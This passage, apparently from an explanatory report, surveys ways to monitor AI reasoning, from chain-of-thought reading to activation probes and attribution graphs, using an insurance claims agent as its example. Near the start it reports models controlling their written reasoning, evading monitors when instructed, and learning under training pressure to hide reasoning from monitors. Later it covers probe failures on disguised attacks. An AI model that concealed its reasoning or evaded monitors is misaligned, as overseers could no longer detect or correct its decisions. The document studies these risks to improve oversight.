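OpenAI also found that Astra could better control its written reasoning. Researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. An insurer has no reason to give its agent such instructions, so the shorter and less informative chains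 in ordinary tests matter more to it.

OpenAI still considered Astra suitable for release because, in its tests, the model stayed within security and safety limits more often than its predecessor. OpenAI also concluded that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried about Astra's looped design, which lets a model reuse its layers before producing a token. They were concerned less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until reasoning became unreadable. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in control.

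### Training the model and its reasoning

Training can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. According to Yeadon and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when training penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged, models learned to write reasoning that evaded the monitor. Suppose the insurer trains its agent by lowering its score whenever the chain of thought mentions earlier claims. The agent could improve its score by ignoring those claims or by still using them without mentioning them, and the insurer could not tell which from the chain of thought.

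Avoiding direct training on the reasoning text does not guarantee that the text shows how the answer was reached. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when models learned to exploit hints more through training that rewarded only results, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but Astra's control over its reasoning text increased during training. The company is still investigating why.

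*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it through compressed reasoning or direct pressure from a monitor. The training also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not lost monitorability, on three safety benchmarks. A buyer can't tell from these results whether a supplier has used such training, or whether it would make a claims agent cite earlier claims. The insurer would have to repeat the tests on its own agent after every change of model.

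### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Many suppliers give customers only a summary of the chain of thought. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a supplier's summary, and the explanation written for the user. Each level can lose information from the one before it or add something misleading. A summary may leave out expressions of uncertainty and revisions, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues present these as possible problems and did not measure how often they occur.

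Suppose the agent writes in its raw text that the plumber's report points to a gradual leak, that one photograph suggests a sudden one, and that the customer has claimed twice before. The summary might include only that the agent "reviewed the evidence and applied the exclusion for gradual leaks". Nothing in it is false, but it omits the conflicting photograph and the earlier claims, both of which a handler would have wanted to know about.

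Even specialist evaluators may lack access to a model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI notes that Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deceptive behaviour, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and so compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. An insurer that wants the raw text for audits should agree on access before it signs a contract, and record whether each stored text is the original or a summary.

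### The stored chain of thought in an audit or dispute

Suppose the customer with the ruined kitchen floor complains, and the insurer retrieves the chain of thought behind the refusal. How much it proves depends on the question:

| Question | What the raw text can show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent write before refusing? | The exact words, if the log is intact | Nothing more |
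| Did the agent open the plumber's report? | Only that it mentioned the report | The log of its tool use |
| Do earlier claims affect refusals of this kind? | A passage relying on them is a warning, but silence proves little | Many runs with and without the earlier claims |
| Did they affect this refusal? | The same | Possibly evidence from inside the model |
| Does the policy cover the damage? | Which facts and clauses to check | The contract and the evidence |

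The last question, whether the refusal was correct, usually matters most to the customer, and the chain of thought can't settle it. If the policy covers the leak, the refusal was wrong, however sincere the written reasoning seems. The agent's real reasons matter when a customer alleges discrimination, when an auditor asks whether the same fault affects other claims, or when the law requires a company to give the actual reasons for a decision, as US credit rules do.

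For those purposes, the text is more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. If the agent wrote that two earlier claims made the customer look dishonest, the insurer has good reason to investigate, and the customer may have useful evidence. If the agent mentioned only the plumber's report, the insurer can't conclude that the earlier claims played no part.

Reruns can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the agent refuses the original file in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 30 of 100 after the insurer removes the earlier claims and changes nothing else. By the formula from the medical study, the earlier claims influenced at least about two-thirds of the refusals ((90 − 30) ÷ 90 = 67%). That would be a serious finding about the agent, but it wouldn't prove that the earlier claims influenced the refusal the customer received, which the agent could have made anyway. Bürger and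 colleagues stress that such experiments support conclusions about many responses, not about a single one.

The insurer should therefore state exactly which parts of its case it has tested. Li and colleagues propose labelling every link in such an argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. An auditor's note on the kitchen claim might read:

- The stored text is the agent's original chain of thought: supported by the supplier's contract and the log.
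- The text includes every factor that affected the refusal: assumed.
- A handler reading the text would notice an improper factor: unsupported, because nobody has tested the handlers on such cases.

To keep reruns possible, the insurer has to store the reasoning along with the claim file as it stood on the day, the agent's instructions and the results its tools returned. It also needs the exact version of the model. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the insurer can test only the replacement, which may respond differently to the same two earlier claims.

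## Detecting errors from a model's internal activations

An internal monitor examines the run that produced the refusal the customer received, whereas rerunning the kitchen claim can't show what led to that refusal. The monitor reads the model's activations, also called hidden states. These are lists of numbers, usually thousands long, that each layer computes for every token.

### How a linear probe works

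The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe, a formula that turns one list of activations into a score between 0 and 1. An insurer whose agent runs on a model with readable activations could build one as follows:

1. Collect past decisions by the agent that experienced handlers have marked right or wrong.
2. Record the activations, h, from one layer at a chosen token in each run, such as the last token of the decision.
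3. Fit a weight for each number in h, and a constant b, so that wrong decisions score high and right ones score low.
4. Choose a threshold using labelled claims that played no part in the fitting.

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. A decision with activations of 2 and 1 gives a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. A decision with activations of 0.5 and 1 gives a total of −1.25 and a score of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.6, only the first would go to a handler.

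A probe takes little extra computation because it uses activations the model already produces. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same check.

Labeling accounts for most of the expense. At the illustrative insurer, handlers would have to mark a whole month's decisions to find 500 errors. Those labels would only train a probe to detect wrong decisions. To train one to detect unfaithful reasons, the insurer would need examples of refusals with known hidden causes, and handlers can't identify those causes from the file.

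### Invented facts in long answers

A language model can do some of the labelling. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. Its labels matched a human's on 84% of 50 items. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Labelling mistakes like these affect both what a probe learns and its measured accuracy.

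The table gives the AUROC for answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The adapter probe adds small trainable parts to the model's layers. The last column shows results for the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty.

| Test | Linear probe | Adapter probe | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 86.7% | 90.5% | 71.4% |
| Long medical answers | 87.3% | 90.6% | 64.7% |
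| Short trivia answers | 94.8% | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics solutions | 86.4% | 87.5% | 79.3% |

The probes' lead on long answers is large, and they kept it on medical questions, which were not in their training data. But the probes learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the uncertainty measures used no labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the activations and how much from the labels. On a smaller Llama model, one of the uncertainty measures beat the linear probe on short trivia answers, 93.8% to 91.8%.

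At a false alarm rate of 10%, the adapter probe caught 72% of invented items in the long factual answers. That rate applies to each item, so a letter with a total of ten names, dates and amounts, all correct, would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag if false alarms were independent. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. When they used the scores to make a model decline risky questions, meaningfully reducing invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

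Unlike linear probes, adapters can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues found a training method that kept these changes very small with little loss of accuracy, but an insurer would still have to retest the altered agent.

The probes target statements that are false about the world, but an insurer worries more about statements that its own file contradicts. For example, a refusal may cite a photograph of old mould that is not in the claim file, even though thousands of other files contain similar photographs. Obeso and colleagues did not design their probes to detect such errors, or false relationships between real things, such as a real plumber's report attached to the wrong leak.

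### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write that it may be wrong and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another model marked the answer in each part as right or wrong, and the researchers trained probes to predict these marks from the activations at the end of the part.

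For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 82% on school mathematics, 84% on harder mathematics and 67% on logic questions. The probe could also save computing time. When the researchers stopped the model at the first answer that scored above 0.85, it wrote about 24% fewer tokens on the harder mathematics, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

These probes worked less well on unfamiliar questions. The one trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 56% on logic questions, barely better than guessing. On olympiad-style problems its AUROC was 69%, and its scores differed from the observed success rate by an average of 25 percentage points. An insurer that trained a probe on water damage claims would therefore have to test it separately on theft claims.

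A probe with a good AUROC can also have poor recall at a particular threshold. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on hard mathematics problems attempted by two Qwen3 reasoning models. Its AUROC was 81% and its scores were well calibrated. To find out what kind of error it missed, the researchers restarted the model many times from different points in each wrong solution. In some solutions, a single step ruined a chain of thought that could have succeeded until then, while in others the model could have recovered right up to the end.

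With the larger model and a cutoff of 0.5, the probe passed 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. It also passed about 80% of wrong solutions to problems the model had almost no chance of solving. Calibration didn't prevent this because most solutions were correct, so the probe could give even a wrong one a fairly high probability of being right.

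The probes also could not show a reviewer where to look, because no individual probe located the step that ruined a solution better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone.

### What broke in Google's production probes

Google DeepMind has used probes in products to detect misuse rather than wrong answers. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a request, and flag people who want help with cyberattacks. Their tests provide rare evidence of how probes perform when real inputs differ from the training data.

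The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then hid requests among whole code repositories in prompts that could approach a million tokens.

| Checker | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
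| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averaged its score over the whole prompt. A 1,000-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.1% of that average. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe scored every group of ten neighbouring tokens and kept the highest result, so it needed only short training prompts.

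Taking the highest score can cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because a long prompt has more places where a harmless passage can score high by chance. One design caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. An insurer faces the same choice if it tests a probe on five-page claim files and then receives a 300-page surveyor's report.

The sliding-window probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The judge missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

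Google's researchers got their best results by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the prompts with middling scores, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. An insurer could similarly use a probe to decide which claims need a slower check.

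### Falsehood, uncertainty or difficulty

A probe learns whatever distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones in its training data, which may not be the error itself. Suppose 60% of the illustrative agent's wrong decisions concern storms, but only 10% of its correct ones do. A probe that detected only the word "storm" would have an AUROC of 75%. It could not distinguish wrong decisions from correct ones among storm claims, and the insurer could get the same result from the claim form.

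*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that some published benchmarks mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can score well on these benchmarks by detecting a recent year in the question. The paper counts a probe as evidence of internal knowledge only if it beats a classifier that uses just the question's features, such as its date, subject and length.

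A subtler shortcut is to predict errors from the difficulty of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict whether it will answer a question correctly better than the activations of a different model that has read the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations were mostly no better. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could do well by recognising questions that are hard for most models.

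The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which suggests they contain some private information about what the model remembers. On mathematical questions, they had no advantage. A measure of difficulty can still help an insurer choose claims for review, but it won't identify the wrong decision among several equally hard ones.

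Probes may also detect whether the model would endorse its answer, which is a problem when the model is confidently wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the model's judgement conflicted with the truth. Probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain one way this can happen. When a model gives a false answer because of a strong association from its training, its internal processes resemble those of accurate recall. An agent that has learned to associate burst pipes with insurance cover might therefore misread an unusual exclusion without showing any sign of doubt.

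Some probes seem to detect more than plausibility or difficulty. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They made some conclusions false by swapping who did what to whom, which kept the words the same. On these, the probe's AUROC was 91.5% when the model had the premises and 59.2% when it didn't, so the probe must have relied on a comparison between the conclusion and the premises. On negated conclusions, however, the AUROC was 93.3% even without the premises, because the false sentences sounded less plausible.

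Even a probe that detects errors well does not identify their cause. A score of 0.9 means that the activations resemble those of past errors, so a handler who receives a flagged refusal knows only that it deserves a closer look, not whether the agent misread the report or relied on the earlier claims. To test whether the pattern a probe finds controls the error, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) pushed the activations of seven models along the probe's direction as they wrote. This corrected none of the errors. Attribution graphs, which map how parts of a model's computation contribute to its output, are one attempt to find causes.

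### What activations add to the text

A business that can afford to label thousands of decisions could also use the labeled decisions to train a checker that reads only the agent's text. The table compares the AUROC of monitors that read activations with that of alternatives that don't.

| Task | With activations | Without activations | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 81% | 77%, from 11 features of the text | Subhnil and colleagues |
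| Conclusions written by a 4-billion-parameter model | 81.8% | 94.7%, from 10 features of the text | Villuri and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no logic, smallest model | 96.4% | 88.7%, from token probabilities | Villuri and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no logic, largest model | 98.9% | 98.0%, from token probabilities | Villuri and colleagues |

On hard mathematics, the probe's lead over simple text features was real but smaller than the five points that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum that would count. The text features included the number and length of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Adding the probe's score to these features improved the result, so the activations contained information that the features missed.

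Errors in the written conclusions were easy to detect from text features because the models often wrote fragments. The logic task removed that clue by allowing only "yes" or "no". The smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions very well, which made it look as if the model had knowledge that its answers didn't show.

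Most of that knowledge was already in the model's output, in the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The model always gave "yes" the higher probability, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, the probe improved AUROC by less than one percentage point over the probabilities alone. *Detection Without Correction* found that measures of output confidence beat probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' comparison of confidence scores, activations did no better than a separate model that read the reasoning.

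These studies mostly used small models and questions with short, definite answers, so they don't establish what activations would add for a large commercial agent that reads claim files. They do show that when a supplier advertises a probe with an AUROC of 90%, the buyer should also ask for the scores of a text-only checker trained on the same labels and, where available, the model's own token probabilities.

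A probe can be worthwhile even if it is no more accurate than a second language model checking the agent's work. It takes far less compute and can produce a score before the agent has written anything. An insurer could use that early score to send a claim straight to a handler.

Text-only methods work with closed models. *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* describes one that measures how the sentences in a chain of thought relate to each other. Its AUROC was as high as 77% in tests that included Claude Sonnet 4. Another option is to have an open model read the closed model's answer and apply a probe to the open model's activations. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, and the AUROC was usually only two to four points lower than with a probe on the model that wrote the answer. This suggests that their probes detect invented facts mostly from how a model processes the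 text, and depend little on private knowledge in the model that wrote it.

### Turning activations into words

A probe outputs a single number, with no explanation for a handler to read. Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a way to translate activations into concepts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures each activation's average effect on what the model later writes, across many contexts. The results indicate which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it writes them.

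In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the research, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that these concepts appear in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparing it to thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, unlike the automatic processing that adjusts their posture.

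Such a tool might show an insurer "fraud" or "previous claims" while the agent reads a file, even if neither appears in the refusal letter, which would give a handler a specific question to investigate. But the paper's main claim is about which concepts a model can report and reason with, and it doesn't follow that wrong decisions involve different concepts from right ones. An error could also arise in the automatic processing that the lens does not translate.

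The insurer would have to measure the lens's recall and false alarm rate on labelled claims before using it as a verifier. If "fraud" appeared as often in correct refusals as in wrongful ones, a handler could not use the word to judge whether a refusal was wrong.

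## Checking reasoning steps by tracing the model's computation

A probe can alert a handler to a suspicious refusal, but its score doesn't show how the agent got from the claim file to its decision. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) is an internal monitor that examines the computation behind each reasoning step a model writes. It maps which parts of that computation contributed to which others, then uses the map to predict whether the step is correct.

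Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), at Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Edinburgh, introduced the method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They tested it on logic and mathematics. An insurer might hope to use such a map on steps like the agent's conclusion that a customer was late, even though it had noted that the customer reported on day 20 of a 30-day limit. The map might show whether the agent reached that conclusion because it compared 20 and 30 incorrectly or because of something else in the file, such as the customer's earlier claims.

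### Replacing part of the model with a readable substitute

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activations separately. People can rarely interpret an MLP's activations directly, because most of its values are active at once and few have a clear meaning on their own.

CRV therefore swaps every MLP for a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input. For each token, the transcoder calculates the activations of 131,072 features, keeps the 128 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining feature then adds its own fixed list of numbers, d, to the output in proportion to its activation, a:

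MLP output ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₂₈d₁₂₈

Because so few features are active, researchers can often work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to multiplication and another to dates. Sparse autoencoders also produce sparse features, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that they reconstruct a set of activations, whereas a transcoder approximates the MLP's calculation. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP while the model runs.

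Zhao and colleagues trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 10 billion tokens of text and 32 Nvidia H200 processors.

### Mapping and classifying one step

When the model finishes a reasoning step, CRV builds an attribution graph at the step's last token. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another represents a contribution. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the formula for its weight:

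edge weight = activation of the source × effect of one unit of the source on the target

Suppose the claims agent has a feature for "time limit" with an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a feature for "late", so the edge between them has a weight of 1.5. A feature for "day 20" has an activation of 2, and each unit subtracts 0.4 from "late", so its edge has a weight of −0.8. Together they add 0.7 to "late", and a researcher could see that the time limit outweighed the date.

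This multiplication works only if doubling a source doubles its effect, which isn't generally true inside a language model. The tracing software makes it true for one text by freezing the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at the values they had when the model processed that text. As a result, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one passage and not another. If the agent overlooked the plumber's report, the graph might show only that the report didn't contribute to the decision.

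CRV next trims the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then calculates three families of statistics:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
- figures for the nodes, such as their average and highest activations and how many are in each layer
- figures for the graph's shape, such as how densely the nodes connect and how long the path is from input to output

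A classifier uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong. Zhao and colleagues used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Because the classifier receives only the statistics, it can learn that one very strong feature often accompanies an error, but not whether that feature represents multiplication or a date.

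### Labelling the steps

The researchers needed labeled reasoning steps generated by the model they were examining, because published solutions don't include the activations that produced them. They had Llama solve Boolean (true-or-false) expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

The researchers labelled the Boolean and arithmetic steps in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged each step. They also asked the original model to write out the expression that remained after the step, and a program calculated whether its value had changed. For example, (3 + 5) × 2 should become 8 × 2, and both equal 16. They kept a step only if the two methods agreed. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because a later step can correctly calculate a result from a wrong number.

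The agreement rule gave cleaner labels but seems to have removed most of the errors. The researchers generated 40,000 arithmetic expressions, and at its published accuracy the model would get about 9,250 of them wrong. Each wrong answer should contain a wrong step, yet the final data contain only about 1,900 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is more likely to remove ambiguous errors. The remaining errors may be easier to detect than those a business would encounter.

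For GSM8K, the researchers relied only on the larger model to judge the steps. In a check on Boolean and arithmetic steps, it agreed with people 84.1% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 87.3% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after a first mistake, and the researchers later removed those steps. The GSM8K labels still look odd, because the judge marked about 577 steps as wrong, while the model got only about 320 of the 1,319 test questions wrong (24%). The cut-off rule allows only one wrong step per solution, so if the researchers used one solution per question, at least 250 solutions with a step marked wrong reached the right answer. In some of them the model may have reached the right answer despite a mistake, and in others the judge may have marked a correct step as wrong.

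### Detection results and workload

CRV had a higher AUROC on all three datasets than the ten alternatives that Zhao and colleagues tried:

| Data | CRV | Best alternative | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.2% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 55.9% |

The best alternative on Boolean steps was the probability of the model's most likely token. On the other two datasets, it was an "energy" score, which combines the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. Neither score needs training.

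CRV's lead over probes is weak evidence that a graph holds more information than a well-chosen probe could extract. On two of the three datasets, the linear probe did best with token embeddings, the numbers that represent tokens before any layer has processed them, so it made little use of the model's computation. Probes in other research reached 82% on intermediate answers in school mathematics, although with a different kind of model. CRV was also not compared with process reward models or any other checker trained to read the text of a step.

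A business would want to know how many alarms CRV raises as well as how well it ranks steps. The researchers report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps. It was 79.2% on Boolean steps, 37.1% on arithmetic and 79.6% on GSM8K. Combining these with the share of wrong steps in each dataset (0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6%) gives the workload for every 10,000 steps:

| Data | Wrong steps | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Alarms that are real |
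|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 20 | 19 | 7,901 | About 1 in 400 |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,664 | 1 in 33 |
| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,436 | 1 in 13 |

A reviewer who picked Boolean steps at random would find an error in about 1 of every 500, so CRV's alarms are barely more informative than chance at this threshold. On GSM8K, the reviewer would still have to read four-fifths of all steps. Even the false-alarm rate on arithmetic would give an insurer too many alarms to review. If the illustrative agent wrote ten correct steps for a claim and false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99%.

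A 95% recall requirement is strict, and a business could accept lower recall in exchange for fewer alarms. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 29% of CRV's alarms on arithmetic flagged real errors, compared with under 6% for the best alternative. The average was 14% on GSM8K and 1% on Boolean steps. The true share of useful alarms could also be higher if the labelling removed many real errors. The Boolean figure is particularly uncertain because the test portion contained only about 50 wrong steps, and the two or three hardest to detect largely determine the threshold.

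### What the classifier may be detecting

Zhao and colleagues argue that wrong steps leave a "structural fingerprint" in the graph, but their tests suggest that the graph's shape matters least. When they removed the statistics on shape, AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3%.

Some of the signal may come from length alone. The transcoders keep at most 128 features per token in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, so the total number of active features should be close to 4,096 times the number of tokens in the problem and the solution so far. Of the five statistics that Zhao and colleagues plot for GSM8K in a conference poster, this total best separates right steps from wrong ones. Its averages for the two groups differ by 0.855 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves, that gap alone would give an AUROC of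 about 73%, slightly more than the full classifier achieved. Wrong steps may tend to come late in long problems, in which case a token count would also flag them. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with a checker that uses only length.

The difficulty of a step could also contribute. In one test, the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked. AUROC was still 86.0% on arithmetic and 70.3% on GSM8K. An early warning like this could be useful, but it may reflect a calculation already going wrong or just a hard next step, since there is no text yet that could contain a mistake.

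### Errors look different in different tasks

A classifier trained on one type of problem usually fails on another:

| Trained on | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best alternative, without CRV | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

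The classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 57.0% on GSM8K, below the energy score's 62.6%, even though GSM8K problems are mostly arithmetic expressed in words. Two of the results are below 50%, so those classifiers tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones.

Training on all three datasets mostly solved the problem for arithmetic and GSM8K but lowered the Boolean result by more than ten points. The insurer would therefore need labelled steps from each kind of reasoning its agent does, such as comparing dates, applying exclusions and adding up invoices.

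### Repairing a step by switching off one feature

CRV's main attraction is that researchers can trace an alarm to particular features and then change them. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14. It should then have added the other 7, but it multiplied 14 by 7 first to get 98 and ended with 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication. The classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually strong feature in a late layer, which the researchers identified as feature 91814 in the last layer and associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and held the feature's activation at zero. This time the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the correct answer, 147.

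In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It calculated 41 correctly but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before that step, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and got −41.

These experiments provide causal evidence, which a probe's score can't. In the first case, the researchers changed one feature and the next step changed too, so the feature's activity affected that particular mistake.

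But one repaired expression doesn't show why the feature was active too early. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. Suppressing it may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", leaving "Add" as the next best choice, while the original error with the brackets arose earlier in the computation. The repair also doesn't establish that the statistics CRV uses are causes of error in general. The researchers don't report how many other errors they tried to fix, how often clamping an unrelated feature would have worked, or how often clamping this one disrupts a correct multiplication. They call the result a proof of concept and "not a general-purpose solution".

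An insurer could use the same kind of experiment to investigate a disputed refusal. Suppose an attribution graph for the kitchen claim contained a strong path from the two earlier claims to the word "refuse". The insurer could clamp the features on that path and run the agent again from the same point. If the agent then paid, the earlier claims probably contributed to the refusal the customer received. Rerunning the agent with an edited file can't establish this. But someone would first have to find the path, and the graphs on the poster still contain roughly 2,000 features after trimming. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering the features to reduce the human labour of labelling them.

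### The graph describes a substitute

CRV analyses a modified model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, while a business would run the original. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and Zhao and colleagues describe both the transcoders' features and the attribution method as incomplete. If the modified model reaches a wrong answer by a different route from the original, even a clear graph could give the wrong explanation for the original's error.

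The approximation may be least accurate when the model makes a mistake, which is when it matters most. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits, which are small parts of a model extracted to explain how it does a task. Most of the extraction methods produced circuits that reproduced the model's correct predictions much better than its particular wrong answers. These circuits differ from CRV's graphs, and the study covers only a few benchmarks, but the results are a reason to test an explanation on the model's failures before using it to explain one.

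The results also come from one small model, released in 2024, that wasn't trained as a reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues chose it because reasoning models search, backtrack and correct themselves, which makes a single step harder to isolate. They don't know whether the same patterns appear in larger models or different designs. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) built an attribution graph for a reasoning model and found features that led the model to write "Wait" before it backtracked. That case study explained one behaviour and didn't test whether graphs can detect wrong steps.

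### Cost and the claims in the press

Building a graph for every step takes far more computing than reading token probabilities or running a probe, by orders of magnitude according to Zhao and colleagues. They present CRV as a scientific tool, "not as a scalable, real-time verifier for production systems". The method also requires full access to the model's weights, so an insurer that buys access to a closed model through a supplier's interface couldn't use CRV unless the supplier ran it.

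In the published repairs, the researchers found the feature, interpreted it and chose the change themselves, and nobody has shown CRV repairing a live system automatically. Some press coverage was more optimistic. VentureBeat's *Meta researchers open the LLM black box to repair flawed AI reasoning* called CRV a possible "critical step toward building more trustworthy AI applications for the enterprise" and described corrections "on the fly", though it noted that CRV is a proof of concept. Open Source For You's *Meta Opens The LLM Black Box With Open Source Reasoning Verification Tech* went further, claiming that CRV can "intervene in real time".

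### Replications and cheaper successors

No independent team appears to have replicated CRV's results on detecting wrong steps. The closest test is by Shen and colleagues, who used the released transcoders to look for unfaithful chains of thought rather than wrong steps. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, CRV ran out of memory on two of their four datasets. On questions about common misconceptions, it classified 68% of chains correctly, compared with 61% for a language model that judged only the text. On algebra problems, CRV classified 63% correctly, compared with 74% for the language model.

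The CIE-Scorer method traces only a few informative tokens in each sentence. It then measures how much the graph of the model's internal computation differs from a second graph based on the written sentences, assuming that a large mismatch indicates unfaithful reasoning. Compared with CRV, it used about half the peak memory and traced about two-thirds fewer tokens. On the two datasets where both methods ran, it was also faster and more accurate, classifying 78% and 77% of reasoning chains correctly.

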